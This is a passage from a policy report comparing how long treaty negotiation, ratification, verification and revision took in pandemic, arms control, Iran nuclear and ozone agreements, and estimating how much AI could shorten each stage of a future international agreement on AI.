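The pandemic talks have a weaker form of the same problem. Companies can often get sequences from open databases or samples from other countries, so governments with large drug industries lose little while the annex is unfinished. Love makes the related point that withholding samples gives poorer countries no reliable leverage. But a new pandemic could start anywhere, and no government benefits from being unprepared.

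Missing facts played a smaller part. Enforceable contracts are much easier to design if someone can trace a genetic sequence from the laboratory that uploaded it to the company that used it, and Love thinks such tracing may be technically impractical. AI could review what is known and write background papers for delegates, but settling whether tracing is practical would take a trial with working laboratories and databases. The working group scheduled an extra session with laboratories for October 2026, 15 months after the group began.

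In the weapons talks, the conference's Swiss president said the next two years would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows states to regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. Much of that decision is legal and moral. The facts that would inform it, such as how often a system attacks the wrong target, are mostly held by armies that don't publish them.

### The small delegations

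The best argument for using AI to help is that many countries have too few people for these negotiations. Medical Brief's *Developing nations plead for fairer treatment access*, which summarises a Reuters report, cites one diplomat's estimate as the pandemic talks began that they would take up to 400 hours. That is ten full working weeks, not counting preparation. A parallel negotiation on WHO's existing emergency rules had more than 20 proposals with some 300 amendments. An ambassador from a developing country said that advanced countries could cover all this but "we cannot". Clare Wenham, who studies global health policy at the London School of Economics, expected small governments to be "totally overwhelmed".

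Disarmament talks have the same problem. *Patterns in participation* (Minor, 2016) examined 13 forums on disarmament and weapons between 2010 and 2014. Lower-income countries were less likely to attend meetings, speak, hold formal roles or file the reports that treaties require. Low-income countries also ratified treaties more slowly on average than high-income ones, except in the case of the treaty banning landmines. These are correlations, and some governments may have skipped meetings that mattered little to them. That would fit the landmine exception, because many poor countries had mines in their own soil and so had a strong reason to join. Still, the missing reports and slow ratifications suggest that help with paperwork could speed up approval as well as bargaining.

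A shortage of people in some delegations can slow the whole negotiation. Countries could have worked through the pandemic agreement faster by discussing several articles at once in separate rooms. India, speaking for WHO's South-East Asia region, opposed this because it could shut out small delegations, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gloves Come Off At Start of Last Round of Pandemic Agreement Negotiations*. AI systems would partly weaken this objection if they could follow several sessions, compare each new draft with a government's instructions and brief its one delegate overnight, as researchers have begun to test. But the delegate could still be in only one room, and under a consensus rule someone has to be present to object.

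Extra capacity may also slow the talks. Fifty countries filed wording for Article 11 with the staff they had, and if drafting took no effort, all 194 members might do so. Small states would also have to trust the tool with their confidential instructions, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. *Effective, inclusive participation can offer a path out of paralysis*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats low trust as a barrier to participation separate from weak capacity. Better-staffed small delegations would probably get fairer terms, which their governments might find easier to ratify, and that is a good reason to help them even if the talks go no faster.

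If the annex passes in May 2027, the pandemic negotiation will have taken 65 months. Negotiators missed the May 2024 deadline 29 months in, when the officials running the talks already had a text they considered ready for consensus. If AI had cut those 29 months to zero, the remaining disputes would still have taken three years, so the whole process would have been only 1.8 times as fast. This overstates the saving, because delegates spent much of the first 29 months on the same disputes. For autonomous weapons, AI would save almost no time.

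### Dates by stage

| Stage | Pandemic agreement | Annex on pathogens and benefits | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Negotiating body created December 2021; first full draft early 2023 | Influenza framework of 2011; Article 12, agreed April 2025 | Informal meetings 2014–2016; expert group from 2017; principles of 2019 |
| Bargaining | February 2023 to 16 April 2025 | July 2025 onwards; deadline moved from May 2026 to May 2027 | No mandate to negotiate; experts to develop an instrument by 2028 |
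| Approval | Adopted 20 May 2025; closed for signature until the annex passes; 60 ratifications needed | Not yet adopted | None |
| Build-up | WHO's own staff to serve as secretariat; first members' conference within a year of entry into force | Laboratory network and databases still under discussion | None |
| Revision | None yet; amendments bind only the states that accept them | None yet | None |

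## US–Soviet arms control: how long trust and inspection took

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union often wanted to limit each other's nuclear weapons, and their experts could usually describe within months how to check a limit. Getting each government to admit the other's inspectors took much longer. American governments had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years when the two sides signed a missile treaty in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter from a history of the American inspectorate. The first inspectors arrived less than seven months after the signing.

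### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 a State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They reported in about two months, and in June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of their proposal to the UN. Under this plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

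Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. Either order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had the bomb, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building one. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

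In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). Soviet diplomats made a similar point at the UN in 1959.

### A test ban in ten days

A ban on nuclear tests looked easier to check, because instruments can detect an explosion from far away. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each bloc, spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to monitor one. They proposed about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, which would record sound, radio pulses, fallout and tremors. They thought the network would detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious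 sites.

Within months new data undermined the estimate. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. American physicists then calculated that a cheat could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern. It seemed to the Soviets that the West was reopening a question the scientists had settled. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

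On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own aircraft and stations, and the ban left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and ended on 25 July, and the treaty took effect on 10 October. The negotiators could work from a draft of such a ban that the United States and Britain had proposed in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Khrushchev and Kennedy, who had set up a hotline in June 1963.

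The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so the three signatories moved their tests underground, and most of the world's nuclear tests took place after 1963. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve that treaty until September 1990, after the two countries had added protocols on inspection, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. A treaty banning all tests was finished in 1996 but is still not in force.

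AI might have helped with part of this, since computers are good at telling earthquakes from explosions, and better seismology would have left fewer suspicious tremors to investigate. But the choice between three inspections and seven depended on how much each government feared spying and cheating.

### What changed before the missile treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles there while offering talks, which began in late 1981. President Reagan proposed that neither side have such missiles. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed a freeze before any American missiles had arrived, which would have left the SS-20s in place. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, records that the negotiations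 languished from November 1983 to March 1985, while the United States began its deployment.

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could miss launchers that moved at night, so a treaty needed inspectors. In the first round, the United States demanded access to nearly any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviets refused. A recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) suggests that some American officials opposed any treaty and wanted the Soviets to refuse, so they argued for inspection terms they knew were unrealistic.

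Three things then changed over about two years. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and the Soviet leadership reconsidered its generals' objections to inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on memoirs and Politburo records, write that the leaders concluded the armed forces were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections would embarrass the officers without weakening the country.

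Gorbachev also stopped tying the missile deal to Reagan's plans for missile defence. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memo arguing for this on 25 February 1987, and the Politburo agreed the next day, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The leaders had probably settled the matter privately beforehand, but once they wanted to drop the position, which had blocked the talks for months, they did so quickly.

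Finally, the Americans scaled down their own demand for inspection at any time and place. They had begun to consider narrower inspections in 1986. In 1987 Moscow surprised them by accepting the demand and offering to go further than Washington was prepared to. American officials then had to consider having Soviet officers in their own weapons plants, and Coe and Vaynman report that Washington eventually decided it could not accept its original proposal. The final treaty let each side inspect the sites on an agreed list and keep a permanent team at the gates of one factory. The argument over verification continued almost to the end. It topped the list of unresolved issues when Reagan's advisers met him in Miami on 10 September 1987, as Vaynman recounts in *Enemies in Agreement*.

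Vaynman gives politics more weight in her book than in her article with Coe. She argues that rivals sign nothing when each is sure the other will cheat, but that a closely monitored deal becomes worth the risk when political upheaval makes them less sure. In 1987 the Americans did not know whether Gorbachev meant what he said, and the Soviets were watching a president weakened by scandal and a lost midterm election. If she is right, part of the wait was for a change of leader in Moscow, which no negotiating tool could have brought forward.

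The one small precedent came in September 1986, when the two powers and 33 other states agreed in Stockholm to let small teams of officers observe large military exercises, with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists counts only five inspections under that agreement in 1987.

### An inspectorate in seven months

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. A military task force had started planning an inspectorate a week earlier. Reagan ordered its creation on 15 January 1988, and on 8 February the first 40 staff of the new On-Site Inspection Agency moved into temporary offices in Washington. Early estimates put the work at up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

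The agency borrowed officers who had commanded missile units, former attachés in Moscow, Russian linguists and some of the treaty's negotiators, so it did not have to train people from scratch. They rehearsed at 31 American missile sites from April to June, while Soviet and American delegations worked out details such as flight call signs and visas. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May, and it took effect on 1 June.

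US inspectors reached Moscow on 1 July. They carried tape measures, flashlights, weight scales and cameras, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. By 29 August they had completed 133 inspections of Soviet sites. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of the three-year elimination period, according to Brookings (2016).

The most advanced piece of equipment, an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, took far longer. The Americans wanted to use it on railcars leaving a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a similar but permitted long-range missile. CargoScan measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, which was enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the design of the permitted one.

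The scanner was still in development when the agency was founded. Soviet engineers laid the foundations for its building during the first treaty year, but the two sides did not agree on detailed terms for its use until 21 December 1989. The X-ray unit was installed a month later. Railcars then left the plant unscanned over American objections, and the US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was probably the highest-level complaint the treaty had yet produced. Experts from both sides spent five days at the plant resolving the dispute, and the scanner became operational on 21 March 1990, 27 months after the treaty was signed.

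Meanwhile, inspectors had been checking railcars by hand. Inspection began so soon largely because the two governments had not delayed the treaty until its best instrument was ready.

### When inspection itself is a danger

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree not to arm, even though arms races are expensive, because inspectors can see too much. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why these agreements are rare, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But a visit meant to show that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

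Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement deters cheating only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which a cheater would lose. G is what a successful cheater would gain compared with being punished, and k is the programme's cost. The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

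Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in each period, monitors have to catch at least a third of attempts. If the chance doubles to one in five, that floor rises to seven-eighths. Faster AI progress could well raise the chance in this way, because a hidden project would need less time to produce something decisive.

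Openness also has an upper limit. The more the monitoring state learns, the more it could gain by using that knowledge to attack or arm. Above some level of openness, it would do better to exploit what it knows than to keep the agreement, so the other state refuses to open up that far. An agreement is possible only if detecting cheating requires less openness than that. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if openness revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

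Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship that took years to build. They could not agree to limit aircraft. Factories that made civil planes could switch to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in store.

When one side refuses inspection, the other can misread the reason, as the United States did with Iraq. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and to the office that handled both his weapons secrets and his personal security. He had reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq did not have, and the United States invaded in 2003.

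The theory fits AI in some respects. A data centre does civilian work with the same chips that could train a dangerous model, which makes it more like an aircraft factory than a shipyard. It also holds model weights, training methods and customers' data, all valuable to a rival. But private companies own many data centres, and inspecting a commercial one would reveal much less about a country's defences than inspecting a missile base.

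Coe and Vaynman's assumption that inspectors with enough access could always detect cheating is harder to apply to AI. Training can be spread over many small sites, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer chips, so even a country that opened every declared data centre might not convince a suspicious rival that it was complying.

### What inspectors would check in AI

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assume a cheating state would spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. They examine three things a treaty might require: a true account of where the AI chips are, no training run above an agreed size, and honest tests of finished models.

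Inspections would naturally begin with advanced chips, because fewer than 20 plants make them and inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. But millions of chips already exist, and nobody has tracked them centrally. Searching for secret data centres would work less well, because a state could hide AI chips among ordinary computers or link small sites together.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are doing. A data centre could log its work to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a sample of its jobs, but they would need a computing facility that both governments trusted not to leak. Another method is to restrict the data links between groups of, say, 128 chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not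 efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data.

Protected areas inside some current chips could let both sides run an agreed test on an AI model without either seeing the other's secrets, and could help show that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. They also point out that researchers do not yet know how to test for many of the properties that would matter for a treaty.

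Their estimates of readiness, from November 2024, are rough:

| Method | What it requires of the inspected state | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Honest reporting, backed by checks | Under a year |
| Inspectors who count chips, with cameras on site | Regular access to data centres | Technically possible now |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Staff who are free to speak | Long precedent in other fields |
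| Limits on data links between chips | Physical access and monitoring, but no access to code | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | One period of physical access | One to two years to develop, about a year to produce and fit |
| New chips that report their own location | Little access after manufacture | At least two years, then over a year to replace most existing chips |

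The verification methods that a government could use soonest require letting foreigners into its buildings, while those that reveal the least need years of development. Scher and Thiergart write that greater access can often substitute for missing technology.

Training runs may also be a weaker sign of danger than they were in 2024. Scher and Thiergart used them as a proxy for dangerous development and expected that a treaty might later have to cover further training of finished models, or their everyday use. Checking everyday use would be much harder, since inspectors would have to account for every running copy of a model.

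### Engineering and willingness

The missile treaty gives a rough idea of how long a simple AI inspectorate would take to build. Counting chips and installing cameras is not obviously harder than measuring missiles, and the Americans began inspections less than seven months after the treaty was signed. If AI systems' task horizons doubled every four months, they would double less than twice in that time. A chip inspectorate would probably take longer, because in 1988 each government knew where its own missiles were, while AI chips are owned by many companies in many countries.

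The add-on processor would take two to three years, or six to nine doublings. AI could shorten some of that, because it improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check much of the work, such as designing a secure chip and hunting for its flaws. If AI halved the development time, the total would fall to between one and a half and two years. Factories would still have to make the devices, technicians would have to install them, and each government's experts would want to confirm for themselves that the other side had not planted a back door. A cheat could also use the same AI skills to break the device.

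Willingness to accept inspection takes the longest to develop and is the hardest part to predict. After 1946, it took more than four decades, a new Soviet leader and a US retreat from its own demands before either side's inspectors entered the other's missile bases. AI drafting tools would have saved little of that time. In April 1987, during the missile talks, the Soviets proposed a draft that included inspections, and the parties signed in December. Even if AI had eliminated those seven and a half months, the six-year negotiation would have gone only about 1.1 times as fast.

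Engineering can still make governments more willing to accept inspection. CargoScan was worth building because it answered one question and kept the rest of the missile secret. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such a device raises the ceiling on inspection, because a state can accept closer checks at less risk. A trusted AI system that examined a rival's model and reported only whether it broke the rules would do the same. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of system very useful but dependent on favourable progress in AI. It is the most plausible way for AI to shorten the political delay as well as the technical one, though each government would first have to believe that the system was not working for the other.

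Engineers can start developing such devices before any government agrees to use them. Scher and Thiergart list several that must be started early, including the add-on processor and computing facilities that both sides trust. If that work waits for a treaty, it will add two or three years to the political delay.

### Dates by stage

| Stage | Baruch Plan | Test ban of 1963 | Intermediate-range missile treaty |
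|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Consultants' report, January to March 1946 | Conference of experts, July to August 1958 | NATO decision, December 1979 |
| Bargaining | June to December 1946, without agreement | October 1958 to July 1963; final talks 15 to 25 July | Late 1981 to December 1987, with a gap from November 1983 to March 1985 |
| Approval | None | Signed 5 August 1963; in force 10 October 1963 | Signed 8 December 1987; in force 1 June 1988 |
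| Build-up | None | No inspectorate; each side used its own instruments | Agency founded January 1988; first inspections July 1988; scanner in use March 1990 |
| Revision | None | No change to the treaty; a cap on underground tests, signed 1974, in force 1990 | Detailed inspection terms agreed December 1989; treaty ended August 2019 after US withdrawal |

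## The Iran nuclear deal: domestic approval and how long agreements last

The US Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty within six months because nearly every senator wanted it. Most senators opposed the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, so President Obama made it in a form that didn't need their consent. The deal took effect six months after negotiators finished the text, and President Trump withdrew the United States less than 28 months later.

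### From a freeze to a full agreement

Iran was enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched much further, a bomb. On 24 November 2013, it agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany on an interim deal meant to last six months. Iran stopped its most advanced enrichment and let inspectors visit its main enrichment plants daily, in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Negotiators missed deadlines for a full agreement in July and November 2014, extended the interim deal each time, and finished the text on 14 July 2015.

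The freeze made a long negotiation safer because Iran could not advance much while it talked. The talks on autonomous weapons have no such freeze.

Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and most of its enriched stock. This was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist, and the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, a nuclear engineer, joined the talks in early 2015 and helped settle most of the technical limits by April.

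AI could have done many of those calculations, but much of the 20-month delay between the two deals came from disputes over how many centrifuges Iran could keep and how soon sanctions would end. Without that delay, the full agreement would have taken effect about four times as fast.

The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement unanimously on 20 July, and the deal's terms then required a 90-day wait. Iran dismantled equipment, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. IAEA inspectors, who already worked in Iran, confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions were lifted that day.

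### Why Obama did not ask for a treaty

A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in July 2015 that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Obama also didn't need new legislation to keep his side of the bargain, because the laws that imposed American sanctions let the president waive them. The State Department called the deal a set of political commitments, which are not legally binding. The voluntary AI commitments of recent years are not legally binding either.

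Congress still passed a law in May 2015, almost unanimously, giving itself time to review the deal, which came to 60 days. It could vote to block the sanctions relief, but Obama could veto that, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With all 100 senators voting, the 34 votes that are enough to defeat a treaty would therefore be enough to save the deal. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on blocking it, two short of the 60 needed, and the review ended a week later.

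Skipping Senate ratification probably saved only a few months compared with a successful treaty. New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, took ten months from signature to entry into force. But a treaty with Iran would have failed, because only 42 senators backed the deal.

### What the shortcut cost

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could immediately revoke a deal that Congress had not approved. The sanctions remained in law and the waivers needed regular renewal, so a president could easily restore the sanctions. Trump did so in May 2018, when he announced that he was leaving the deal.

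Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. By 2026 Iran had built up more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, and inspectors could no longer check most of the places where the uranium might be, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الأمن يقر بحث تنفيذ عقوبات إيران*.

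Making the Iran deal a treaty would not have bound Trump much more tightly in law. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, and Trump left the 1987 missile treaty without one too. Support from both parties might have made leaving the Iran deal politically harder, but the deal lacked it.

### The return of UN sanctions

In the Syrian case, punishing a violation required a new Security Council vote, which Russia could veto. The Iran negotiators reversed the effect of the veto, so that it would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any participant could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. This "snapback" power was due to lapse on 18 October 2025.

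Britain, France and Germany started the 30 days on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before that date. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, explained its uranium stocks and joined talks with the United States, according to Reporter.gr's *Ιράν–Ευρώπη*. China and Russia proposed extending the talks until April 2026, but four council members voted in favour and nine against (NZ Herald's *'Legally void': Iran vows never to bow to pressure over nuclear sanctions*). The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

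The mechanism worked on schedule, but it didn't settle the legal argument. Shafaq News' *Russia* reports that China and Russia say nobody could use it after the American withdrawal. In 2026 they voted against discussing enforcement in the council, but eleven members outvoted them. The sanctions didn't produce a new deal either. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and talks to end the war had brought no breakthrough by early November, according to The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026).

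### Routes to approval

A US president can make international commitments without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress authorises most of these executive agreements by simple majority, usually in advance through a broad law. On a few subjects, such as command of the armed forces, a president can make them without Congress. Presidents can also make political commitments, like the Iran deal, which are not legally binding.

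In the European Union, member governments authorise the talks, the European Commission usually negotiates, and the European Parliament must normally consent before the governments conclude the agreement. If the subject falls partly under national powers, every member state usually has to ratify too. To avoid waiting for these ratifications, the EU often provisionally applies the parts that fall under its own powers.

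In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the most important treaties and usually meets every two months. The State Council, the country's cabinet, approves many others. The Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand whether to approve a treaty, so a delay usually means they have chosen to wait.

| Route | Who has to agree | A quick case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
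| US treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Test ban of 1963: two months | Cap on underground tests: 16 years |
| US agreement with Congress | President and a majority of each house | At signature, if a law already allows it | Trade deal with Colombia: almost five years |
| US president alone | President | At signature | Set by the president |
| European Union | Member governments, usually the European Parliament, sometimes every member state | Paris Agreement on climate: five and a half months | Trade deal with Canada, signed in 2016: several member states had still not ratified nine years later |
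| China | Standing Committee or State Council | Paris Agreement: four and a half months | Treaty banning all nuclear tests: signed in 1996, never ratified |

When governments want an agreement, approval usually takes between two months and a year. If AI task horizons double every four months, that is enough time for up to three doublings. The slow cases can go on indefinitely, and better drafting would not have sped them up.

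### What slows ratification

Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied 2,595 treaties, signed between 1959 and 2007, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties are useful for comparison because their texts are much alike. Haftel and Thompson measured the months from signature to entry into force, using a statistical method that also counts treaties not yet in force when the study period ended. About half took effect within two years, and more than a fifth were not in force by 2007, including one that France and Chad signed in 1960.

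Haftel and Thompson scored each country from zero, if treaties need no legislative approval, to three, if approval takes more than a simple majority. They gave each pair of countries the stricter country's score. Their model predicts that nearly all treaties with a score of zero take effect within five years, but only about half do if two chambers must approve. In an extreme case, Belgium's treaty with Colombia needed the support of two federal chambers and three regional governments.

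Politically closer countries also ratified faster. Pairs of countries that always voted alike in the UN General Assembly could expect to finish ratifying in about 20 months, while pairs somewhat less aligned than average needed about 40. This suggests that agreements between the United States and China could be slow to ratify.

Haftel and Thompson also asked why governments sign treaties that then get stuck. American negotiators told them that they expect every treaty they start negotiating to be ratified, so failure usually surprises them. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it quickly, but the Russian parliament never did. Richer countries ratified somewhat faster, perhaps because they had more staff to study the politics on both sides. AI might help by forecasting which committee or lobby will object, early enough for negotiators to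 change the text. It would probably help small countries most, as it might in the pandemic talks.

Investment treaties are a fairly easy test, however. Few voters have heard of them, and most governments sign them only with partners they expect to ratify. Limits on a leading industry would face far more opposition.

### Do executive agreements end sooner?

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long American treaties and executive agreements last. He recorded when each of the 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 in the State Department's annual list disappeared from it. Only 5 per cent were treaties. He then estimated each agreement's yearly risk of ending, adjusting for its subject, the partner country, the president and the president's strength in the Senate.

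By 2012, a typical treaty from the start of the period had a 15 per cent chance of having ended, compared with 50 per cent for an executive agreement. The gap remained when Nyarko dropped the shortest-lived tenth of the executive agreements, which may have been deals a president made alone. He argues that spending political effort to win two-thirds of the Senate signals that a president intends to keep the promise. The gap was slightly wider when the president was weak in the Senate and winning those votes took more effort, but he calls this evidence preliminary.

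Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignored how long each agreement was meant to last. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on American farm exports between 1957 and 1967, each replacing the last as prices and needs changed. Nyarko's method would count every replacement as an ending, although the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's sample, which included 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with unpredictable subjects.

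Her objection weakens Nyarko's result considerably. If many executive agreements ended on schedule, a 50 per cent chance of ending is weak evidence of broken promises. Neither studied deals like the one with Iran, which was not legally binding, came after Nyarko's period, and did not end on schedule.

### Haste or opposition?

Presidents have a reason to use quick routes for agreements their opponents dislike, and a new government is most likely to abandon those same agreements. Quickly approved agreements would therefore tend to collapse early even if speed did no harm, so the Iran deal, though often cited as proof, does not establish that haste makes agreements fragile. Nyarko adjusted for the president's general strength in the Senate, but not for how much opposition each agreement faced. The wider gap in durability under weak presidents also fits this explanation, since a weak president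 can win two-thirds of the Senate only for agreements that both parties like.

Agreements that were quick but popular help separate the two explanations. The 1963 test ban took two months from signature to entry into force, won 80 votes to 19 in the Senate and is still in force. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2 within three months of its signing in 1972, and it lasted 30 years. The Chernobyl notification treaty is also still in force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took more than seven years to enter into force, and Canada still withdrew. These few selected cases suggest, but can't prove, that opposition shortens an agreement's life more than speed does.

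The Iran negotiations took 20 months, so they were not especially hasty either. Only the American approval was quick, and more time alone would not have won over the opponents.

Still, a slow approval can give a president time to buy support. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex to win Republican votes for New START. The treaty stayed in force through Trump's first term, and President Biden extended it in 2021. Obama made no bargain on that scale for the Iran deal, and it is unclear what would have satisfied its critics.

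Even with the quick route, Iran largely kept to the limits for more than three years. An AI agreement that lasted as long would cover about nine doublings of task horizons. Such an agreement may be worth having if the alternative is none, provided governments use the time to prepare a more durable one.

### Exit terms and expiry dates

The Iran deal was also designed to weaken over time. Its main limits on centrifuges were due to end after about ten years and those on enrichment after 15. Critics complained that Iran could simply wait for them to expire. Yet an end date can make an agreement possible. Koremenos gives the example of the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected their exports to grow. They could agree because the quotas would soon be open to renegotiation. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from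 39 to 31 per cent.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop, Finke (2026) considers how a cap on the computing power used to train AI models should end. None of the eight comparable agreements he examined stated the conditions under which its goal would count as achieved. Their provisions for ending mostly dealt with members who wanted to leave early.

Finke proposes a five-year term for the cap. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it safely, addressing the risks of AI systems out of human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

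The notice period exists because a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up with its members. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so with that much warning a member could start building in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up.

A longer notice period would give the remaining members more time to respond to a departure, but it would also make governments warier of joining. Finke doesn't discuss what happens if a member leaves because it expects to win the race.

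A five-year term contains 15 doublings at four months per doubling. The cap would slow that progress, but Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models beneath it, so the same computing power would produce a more capable system each year. The parties would probably have to lower the cap during the term, and each change could need a new round of approvals unless the treaty allowed tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a set date.

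Finke also warns that with a fixed end date, companies that expect the cap to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press their governments.

The most important term is what happens if the parties disagree when the agreement is due to end. Under Finke's plan the cap lapses, so a government can end it by refusing every proposal. The Iran negotiators instead made the sanctions return by default, so Russia and China could not block them. An AI agreement could similarly keep the cap in place until the parties agree to lift it. However, Finke warns that governments are more likely to break an agreement they see no way out of, and the leading AI powers might not sign one at all. A compromise would be to make only the two-year extension automatic, so that no government could end the cap alone at the first deadline or be bound by it forever.

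### Dates by stage

| Stage | Interim deal | Nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Secret US–Iranian talks in Oman, 2012–2013 | Interim deal of November 2013 |
| Bargaining | October to 24 November 2013 | February 2014 to 14 July 2015; outline agreed 2 April 2015 |
| Approval | No vote needed; in effect 20 January 2014 | Security Council vote 20 July 2015; review by Congress ended 17 September; adopted 18 October |
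| Build-up | More visits by existing IAEA inspectors | Iran removed equipment and uranium; in effect 16 January 2016 |
| Revision | Extended July and November 2014 | No amendments; US withdrawal 8 May 2018; UN sanctions back September 2025 |

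## The Montreal Protocol: correcting an agreement after it is made

The limits in the Iran deal were designed to loosen with time, but governments tightened those in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The first version only required members to halve their use of the most damaging chemicals from mid-1998. In 1992, governments agreed to end that use by 1996, and the tighter limits bound every member without new ratifications. If governments could correct an AI agreement in this way, a modest one signed soon might be better than a strict one signed late.

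### From a research pact to a ban

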